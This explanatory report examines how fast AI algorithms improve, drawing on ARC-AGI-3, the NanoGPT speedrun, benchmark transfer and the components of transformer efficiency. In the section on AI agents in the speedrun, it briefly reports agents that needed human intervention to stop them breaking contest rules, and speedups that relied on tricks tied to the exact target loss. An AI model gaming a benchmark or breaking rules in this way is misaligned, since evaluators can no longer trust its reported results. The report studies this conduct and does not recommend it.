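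The difference is in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and an adapted one that also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tripled an earlier model's score without any new training by changing two such settings, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

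By mid-November the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On the standard setup, however, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so whether the benchmark is nearly saturated depends on which setup is used.

These times don't measure the rate of algorithmic progress. No system scored near the top when these tests came out, so there is no earlier figure for the training compute needed to reach a top score. The later models may also have used far more training compute. The time to saturation depends on how hard the designers made the test and how quickly scores rise once a model can do the basic task.

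The times also don't show that the benchmark itself sped anything up, because a model that gets better at general reasoning will improve even on tests that nobody was aiming at.

Results from smaller, cheaper models suggest that efficiency can lag behind capability. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The best models could solve nearly all of the newer test before a small model could solve much of it.

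ARC Prize's public contests come closer to measuring efficiency, because all entries run under strict compute limits. The winner in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per task. But the limits apply only to running the entries, and contestants can start from models that someone else paid to train.

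## What do races to train a small language model show?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score in the shortest time. It is the closest thing to an experiment on how algorithms improve with a very tight feedback loop. A training run now takes less than two minutes, the score is a single number, and record holders publish their code, so the next entrant can build on it.

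According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation, entrants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 4% (e^−3.28). The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Entrants can change the model's design, the optimiser and almost anything else, but not the text it learns from. Results vary from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

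The race started from Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup (METR, 2026).

| Date | Record (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's reproduction |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, new encoding of word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon optimiser |
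| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Several small changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |

The record training time stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by about 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

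### Muon and FlexAttention

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. AdamW, the standard optimiser, scales the adjustment to each number separately. Muon treats the adjustment to a whole matrix as one object, G, which one can write as

G = U S Vᵀ

Here U and V describe a set of perpendicular directions, and S contains the strength of the push in each direction. Usually a few directions get most of the push. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, which pushes about equally hard in every direction in the set.

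Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Instead, Muon scales G down and applies a formula five times, so that each strength x becomes

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The strengths still differ, ranging from roughly 0.68 to 1.13, but the inventors found that the differences hardly mattered. According to the contest's documentation, Muon needs about two-thirds as much training text as the older optimiser and adds less than 2% to the running time. Many of Muon's details came from an earlier race to train image classifiers.

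Adopting FlexAttention required much less invention. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to earlier ones, and comparing every piece with all the others takes a lot of computation. FlexAttention, a tool in the PyTorch programming library, lets programmers efficiently calculate only the comparisons they choose. Soon after its release, one entrant switched to it and cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.03.

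METR's April review classified that change as shallow, meaning it mostly involved adopting an existing tool or tuning settings. Shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup.

### Thirtyfold, but over how long?

In his 2026 analysis of the contest, Gundlach asked Claude to read each record's log and assign the record to one category, such as architecture or optimiser. He then spot-checked the results. Architecture contributed most, but the split is rough because a record that combined several changes got only one label.

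He also had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, estimate how many operations each record used. Operations fell almost as much as clock time. Other savings, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed only a factor of about 1.1 to the total gain of roughly 30-fold. The documentation is consistent with this. By January 2025 the amount of training text had fallen nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) to 0.73 billion, while the time had fallen 15-fold.

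The factor of 1.1 is probably a net figure, though. Three records from autumn 2024 came from spreading Muon's calculations across the chips, upgrading PyTorch and using lower-precision numbers. Together they cut the time by a factor of 1.33, so other changes must have made each operation slower, unless the estimates of operations are off. The 2024 starting code was also efficient already, which left less to gain from better software than in 2019.

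Gundlach spreads the 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives a factor of about 1.6 a year. Over the contest's own 22 months, the 31-fold speedup is a factor of 6.5 a year, or a halving every 4.4 months. Other ways of dividing up the same records give an even wider range:

| What the rate counts | Total gain | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gains, spread over the years since GPT-2 | 30 | 7 years | 1.6 |
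| All gains, over the contest's lifetime | 31 | 22 months | 6.5 |
| Records up to mid-January 2025 | 15 | 8 months | 70 |
| Records since then | 2.1 | 14 months | 1.9 |
| Only ideas invented in the contest | 1.6 | 22 months | 1.3 |

The gap between 1.6 and 6.5 arose mainly because the early entrants were using ideas that other people had spent years developing. METR's review sorted the records by where their ideas came from and found that imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ones 3-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The rate of 6.5 a year therefore counts the results of years of earlier research as progress made in a few months of racing.

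Spreading the gain over seven years corrects for this, but it assumes that Karpathy's 2024 code was about as good as OpenAI's 2019 methods. The resulting estimate also leaves out gains from better training text, which the contest doesn't allow. Gundlach's rough adjustment for better text raises the total gain to around 300-fold and the yearly factor to about 2.2.

Original changes also took much more work than copied ones. In July 2026, METR (2026) used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's reading of the code to estimate the human effort behind the records. An original change took roughly eight times as much work per 1% improvement as a copied one. Each 1% cost about $200 of labour before the 19th record and about $2,500 after it. Surprisingly, the cost per 1% stayed about the same as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The contributors said they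 had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Some of the speedup comes from tailoring entries to the contest. Entrants once used a compiler setting that took about 25 minutes to prepare the code before the clock started and saved around three seconds of the timed run. The organisers banned it after the 21st record. Gundlach's own laboratory experiments implied a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun's rate would give a 6.77-fold gain over the same period. He suspects that over-fitting to the benchmark explains part of the difference, but also that his experiments missed some real improvements.

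The contest is good evidence that a tight feedback loop helps people collect and combine known ideas quickly. METR estimates that all the records together took about 1,650 hours of work, less than a year for one full-time person. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the research behind imported ideas and much of the time people spent thinking, but it's still very little work for a 31-fold speedup.

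The evidence on new ideas is weaker. Since January 2025, the record time has halved about every 13 months, only slightly faster than the 16-month halving on ImageNet. The later records came from a small group working part-time, so a larger group might have found new ideas faster. Also, no comparable group worked on the same problem without a race.

### Do the gains hold for larger models?

The gains shrink somewhat but mostly hold in models up to about ten times the size of the original. Frontier models are far larger, and the contest's results can't show whether the gains would hold for them.

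A second track of the speedrun starts from a 350-million-parameter model and has a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach finds that its gains look very similar to those on the main track. Most of the second track's gains came in a single step, when entrants scaled up what had already worked on the small model. He also compares the small model with one of 1.5 billion parameters and finds similar gains, though slightly larger ones at the small size.

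In October 2024, the organisers scaled up the recipe of the time to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. The run cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. By then, the recipe trained the small model about 3.5 times as fast as the starting point. So most of the gain carried over to a model twelve times as large, but the great majority of the records were set after that run.

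Another race, the leaderboard of Karpathy's nanochat project, gives a rough check. Entrants try to match GPT-2's score on a collection of language tests and can choose any model size. An example run in the project guide on Mintlify took about three hours and 4.3 × 10^19 operations. If the largest GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, it used about 9 × 10^20 operations, and the compute needed would have fallen about 21-fold, or by a factor of 1.5 a year over seven years. That is close to Gundlach's 1.6, even though it includes gains from better training text. But OpenAI never published how long it trained GPT-2, and Gundlach thinks the true figure could be three times higher or lower.

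Muon's advantage, for example, shrinks in larger models. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimisers they compared were Muon and other methods that treat each matrix as a whole. These methods had a 1.4-fold advantage in a model about the size of the speedrun's, but most of that advantage had gone at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of two optimisers could also flip during training, so the method that wins a short race may be slower in a longer run.

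On the other hand, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models, both adopted Muon. They presumably found it worth using, but this doesn't show how much compute it saved. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, agrees that some of the speedrun's other techniques are unlikely to scale, particularly those that force extra structure on the network.

Gundlach found no clear example of a strongly scale-dependent improvement among the records. A race between small models would tend to miss such improvements.

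### AI agents join the race

AI agents at first failed to reproduce human records but have since set a few of their own, mostly by recombining known methods. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether agents given the code for one record could reproduce the next. It had 19 such tasks, with optional hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

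Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR's review rated all four as shallow or moderate, but it rated many recent human records that way too. One of the agents, Station, found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone realising.

#### Copying and inventing

The clearest evidence on whether agents can invent comes from a third track, where entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and the winner is whoever reaches the target in the fewest training steps. The AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work on this track for about two weeks in the spring, and they did around 10,000 runs (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

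Both agents could read other people's entries and relied on them heavily. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

By August the best human claim had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models, which had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the best human claim. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

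GPT-5.5 had done far better in May, when it could read other entries. But it had much more time and some human help then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Results also vary a lot. Two runs of the same model are typically about 54 steps apart after a day.

Most of the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. Kimi K3, for example, redesigned Muon's formula to make the strengths almost exactly equal, but rejected the idea when a real training run came out slightly worse.

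#### Starting from a well-optimised record

Agents have made much less progress on the main track, where people had already found most of the easy gains. For its July study, METR started six models from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their code.

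The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable. Some of the rest came from tricks that depended on the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training text, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

METR converts such results into an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would have achieved the same speedup as the agent. Below that budget, spending on the agent yields a larger speedup than spending on a person. The horizon for Opus 4.8 was $3,300, but this figure depends heavily on the cost of human progress. It would be $120 if a 1% gain by people cost $1,000, and $14,400 if that gain cost $10,000.

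Later automated work has still made only small gains on the main track. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* describes a system that cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or about 3%. The same system also beat the best community result on autoresearch, Karpathy's 2026 setup for letting agents run training experiments on their own. It scored 0.9109 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, which is just under 3% lower than the community's 0.9372. Karpathy's setup had already produced speedups in nanochat, according to METR.

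Speedups in AI companies' own tests can be much larger. Data Science Dojo, an education company, reports that Claude Mythos 5 made a small model train 69.61 times as fast in one of Anthropic's tests. A gain that large is possible only if the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are different models, but different starting code probably explains most of the gap between the 70-fold speedup and the 1.5% one.

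The companies drew modest conclusions from their wider evaluations. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three new models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

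## Do gains on one benchmark carry over to others?

An improvement that raises a language model's score on one benchmark usually raises its scores on most others too, but the size of the gain varies widely. The same change can raise a mathematics score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, yet barely affect a creative writing score. Some of this variation reflects real differences between abilities, but some probably comes from developers fitting their models to particular tests, which would make the measured rates of progress too high.

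### One method, many tests

Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, allows a fairly direct comparison because developers applied it to models they already had. In August 2025, Ho and Berg estimated its compute-equivalent gain for Epoch AI, meaning how many times more pre-training compute would give the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It was also on the order of tenfold on MATH Level 5 and on Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics contest.

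Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar central estimate, with a range from 1 to 100. This comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which is a guess.

The gains differed even between these rather similar tests. With a 64,000-token thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH.

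Ho and Berg looked at all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection with scores for both a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of these benchmarks, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning made little difference on GeoBench, where a model guesses where someone took a photo, or on a test of writing engaging fiction. Stories are hard to grade automatically, and weak image skills may hold models back on GeoBench. But reasoning models did better on VPCT, which also uses images. Several also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute. Ho and Berg think it matters how easily answers can be checked, but they found it hard to predict how much reasoning would help on a given test.

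Part of the tenfold gain comes from using more computation when the model answers. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text, and it contributed about as much to the gain as the training did. The benchmarks consist mostly of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether the gains will extend beyond mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence comes from.

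### Falling prices, test by test

Price data cover more benchmarks and more models. For Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues (2025) chose a series of record scores on each of six benchmarks. They then tracked the lowest price per token of any model that matched each score, leaving out reasoning models. The price of matching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

Their fitted price lines let us compare tests at the same starting model. Each figure is the factor by which the price fell in a year.

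| Benchmark | From GPT-4's score | From GPT-4 Turbo's score | From GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 16 | 36 | – |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42 | 46 | 870 |
| MATH Level 5 | 73 | 160 | 700 |
| MATH-500 | – | 170 | 700 |
| Chatbot Arena (people vote for the better answer) | 76 | 250 | 180 |

The price of matching GPT-4 fell almost five times as fast on Chatbot Arena as on MMLU. But the starting score matters at least as much as the test. On GPQA Diamond alone, the price fell by a factor of 42 to 870 per year, depending on the starting score. The trends that start from GPT-4o's score cover only seven to nine months, so their yearly rates are extrapolations.

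Sellers also cut prices when chips get cheaper or when competitors force them to. *The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes from better algorithms, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, since reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many more tokens. They then examined how this cost varied with score and date, keeping only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

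Next, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers have little room for a markup on these models, so a slower fall in the prices of these models suggests that competition caused part of the overall fall. Finally, they divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware, a factor of about 1.4.

| Yearly factor by which the cost of a given score fell | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
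|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper chips | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Costs fell more than twice as fast for mathematics as for science, but the difference almost disappears among open-weight models, so it may have come from competition rather than faster technical progress in mathematics. The yearly factors for open-weight models are rough estimates, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. They dropped to 0.85 and 1.9 when Gundlach and his co-authors included every open-weight model, even those that were poor value. For SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, there were too few open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition.

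A benchmark whose scores rise faster doesn't necessarily show faster algorithmic progress, because its scores may also respond more to spending. At constant cost, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 2.2 a year on Mock AIME, compared with 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.68 on GPQA Diamond. But extra spending also raises the log-odds much more on Mock AIME. Dividing each yearly gain by the gain per unit of log cost shows how much spending the new methods replaced each year, which was 1.5, 1.2 and 1.2 units of log cost, respectively. The threefold difference in how fast scores rose becomes a small difference on this measure.

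### The length of tasks that models can do

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. This measure puts different fields on a common scale, but it doesn't isolate algorithmic progress, because more training compute also lengthens the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks from published scores and the time people need for each task. On software, science questions and mathematics contests, the horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months.

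Tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or web pages had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but those horizons grew about as fast. Computer use was roughly two years behind, and inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the lag. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, they accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined.

Later measurements of cybersecurity tasks gave a similar pace. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with a limited number of tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI also used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software over the same period. But three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months for cybersecurity,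 and two later models did much better than either cybersecurity trend predicted. Those models solved nearly all the longest tasks, so the suite can no longer measure them properly.

Self-driving is the main exception. Tesla's system improved by one doubling about every 20 months. It was also the only case for which METR used real-world data instead of a benchmark, and METR had to measure it differently. The slower pace could reflect the technology, the measurement method or the gap between benchmarks and the real world.

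#### How firm are the doubling times?

Errors in the human completion times for METR's software tasks affect the time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks has a bigger effect on the trend. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

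A doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same thing at every length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If other fields also have ranges of task length over which difficulty barely rises, a field could seem to improve quickly just because its models are passing through one.

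The newest results add tasks that depend on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is good evidence that models are weaker at such tasks, but one round of results can't show whether they are improving more slowly.

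### Do the gains survive fresh questions?

The simplest way to check whether models have been fitted to a particular test is to try them on a new test of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

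The newer classifiers lost no more accuracy on the new test than the older ones. They should have lost more if researchers had gradually fitted their classifiers to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Fitting to the test is therefore unlikely to explain much of the measured progress on ImageNet, despite years of work on the same images.

Language models pose a different problem, because their training text can include the test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems that match the GSM8k test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word tended to have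 larger gaps between the two scores, which suggests they had partly memorised the test. The best models showed little sign of memorisation, and even the models with large gaps could solve many of the new problems.

Developers can also raise their scores through how they submit models. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that publishes only the best of many versions benefits from luck as well as quality. Access to Arena users' questions also helps. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a similar automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The fast price declines on Chatbot Arena may therefore partly reflect developers tuning their models to please its voters.

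#### Easy questions and realistic work

Fresh questions of the same kind can't show whether gains carry over to different kinds of work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

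Occasional random errors could explain most of that drop, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right would all be right only about 89% of the time. The type of error is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text or symbols. Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that would be surprising to fail, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

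METR has found a larger gap in software. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which can pass a program that is hard for anyone else to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

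Better benchmarks can't easily remove this gap, because developers also train on automatically scored tasks. A note for METR (2026) by one of the main contributors to the time horizon work explains that a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies train on to avoid overstating real performance at all.

### Scores that rise together

Despite these differences, a single measure of a model's overall capability predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On average, the capability scale from Ho and colleagues accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on a benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on one with more than 40. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

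The scale also predicts results outside the data used to build it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with METR time horizons to relate capability to the logarithm of the horizon. On the remaining models, this relationship explained 85% of the variation. When they repeated the test with each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average, although it tests programming and METR's tasks are mostly software too.

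Specialisation may explain that odd result. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

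A common factor across benchmark scores is good evidence that gains don't come mostly from tuning models to individual tests. If developers tuned their models only to a few popular tests, those models would fall behind on the others, and a single scale would fit the scores badly.

It is much weaker evidence that a gain on one test causes gains elsewhere. The models span several years, and later ones are usually larger, with better training data and more post-training, so scores on any two tests would rise together even if developers had worked on each ability separately. Estimates that hold compute fixed partly avoid this problem. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, those estimates were fairly close for general knowledge and hard mathematics, at about 3.5-fold and 4.4-fold a year. But both gains were measured on exam-style tests with definite answers, and many of the benchmarks behind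 the single scale are also of this kind.

### How much could fitting to a test inflate the rate?

A gap between benchmark scores and real ability doesn't change the measured rate of progress if the gap stays the same size. Every classifier lost accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs, but progress measured on them would have shown much the same trend. Fitting models to a test inflates the rate only if the fitting increases over time. That may have happened with language models. Cottier and colleagues thought that using knowledge of benchmarks to guide training had become more common since 2024. The median price decline in their data also rises from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when they use only models from 2024 onwards, though real improvements could also have caused this.

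Suppose a developer tunes a model to MMLU-Pro and raises its score from 60% to 65% without making it any more capable. Based on Mertens and colleagues' estimate of how scores on this test rise with compute, the extra five points would look like a 1.9-fold saving in compute. If the true rate of algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, the measured rate would be 5.6-fold a year if all the tuning happened in one year, but only 3.4-fold if the same amount built up over five years.

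Estimates over short periods are therefore much more vulnerable. Estimates that follow record-setting models are too, because the smallest model to reach a given score is more likely than most to have benefited from memorised questions or heavy tuning. Catch-up estimates have both weaknesses. Averaging many benchmarks helps if developers tune to only a few of them.

Even so, memorisation alone is unlikely to explain the highest rates. If the true rate were 3 a year, tuning would have to raise an MMLU-Pro score from 40% to about 68%, with no gain in ability, to make the rate look like Scher's median of 16 for two years. The gaps on GSM1k were at most 8 points, and small for the best models. But those results are from 2024, and developers have since trained heavily on tasks that resemble benchmarks.

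That kind of training does more than help a model memorise answers. A model that has practised on thousands of software tasks with automatic tests really is better at such tasks, including new ones, so a fresh set of questions won't reveal a problem. The measured rate is then accurate for that kind of task but a poor guide to others. It probably describes these kinds of work worst:

- seeing and acting in the physical world, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee, according to METR
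- choosing research directions or judging arguments, where nobody can quickly check the answer
- projects that depend on other people or on long familiarity with the work, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out
- work that needs to be right 98% of the time or more, since current task sets are too small to measure such high reliability

Models are clearly weaker at some of this work, but there is little evidence on how fast they are improving at it. METR doesn't know whether benchmarks overstate real performance by a constant factor or whether the gap is growing. If the factor is constant, other abilities improve at the measured rate but reach a given level later, as computer use seemed to be doing in 2025. Self-driving doesn't fit that pattern, because its doubling time is several times as long. If people build benchmarks mainly for abilities that are about to improve, there will be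 the least data on the abilities that improve most slowly.

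## Do the gains come from new algorithms, better data or more compute?

All three contribute, and their shares depend on the benchmark. Up to 2023, much of the measured progress in text prediction probably came from two inventions that saved more compute as training runs grew. Improvements that help equally at every scale seem to have contributed less. Better data probably matters more for scores on exams and other tasks.

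The evidence on text prediction comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to rebuild the 8-month halving time, which implies a total gain of 22,000-fold, from its parts. Their November 2026 revision changed several figures, and the gain they could account for fell from 6,930-fold in the 2025 version to 3,360-fold. Much of the published commentary still uses the older numbers.

### Taking a transformer apart

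Gundlach and colleagues tested their component swaps on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each gain in the table is the factor by which the newer component cut the compute needed.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each block, not after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser in place of SGD, an older one | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order in place of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
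| SwiGLU in place of GeLU (functions applied inside the network) | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

These gains were generally smaller than the ones the inventors had reported. They also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old parts back at once to imitate an early transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the imitation, not the 3.55 times expected from the individual gains. They attribute this to old parts working worse in a modern design than in the one they came from.

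All the tested changes together, including the step from the LSTM to the transformer, gave the 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates put the further gains at about 3-fold from better datasets, 1.6-fold from better tokenizers and 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Multiplying these four gains gives about 76-fold, which leaves a 290-fold gap to explain.

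### Two curves with different slopes

Most of the gap could come from scale-dependent improvements. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent α was −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. The imitation of an early transformer had an exponent of −0.089, so most of the change in the exponent came with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer rather than with later refinements.

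A modest difference in slope can greatly change how much compute a design needs. Suppose two designs do equally well with 1 unit of compute. To halve its avoidable loss, the old design needs 1,000 times as much compute and the new one needs 100 times as much.

| Avoidable loss | Old design needs | New design needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
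| 1/8 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

Suppose that everyone switches to the new design, nobody invents anything else, and the largest training run grows tenfold a year. It reaches 100 units of compute after two years, 10,000 after four and 1 million after six. The gain over the old design rises from 10-fold to 100-fold to 1,000-fold, growing about 3.2-fold a year. On a graph, this would look like steady algorithmic progress even though only the amount of training compute had changed.

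The rate also depends on the older model chosen for comparison. Progress is 3.2-fold a year when measured against the old design, but there is none when measured against the first model with the new design. Gundlach and colleagues find the same thing with real designs. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

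The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020, a study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended a more even split for the same increase, with roughly 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text.

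Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula is right and calculated how much more compute the older advice would have required. They didn't test this correction by training models. By their equation, the gain is only about 1.2 at 10^20 operations. It reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, and would be about 18 at 10^24.

At the 2023 budget, their total has three parts:

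- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
- 3.7-fold from the corrected split between parameters and text
- 2.6-fold from improvements they treat as equally useful at every scale, mostly mixture of experts

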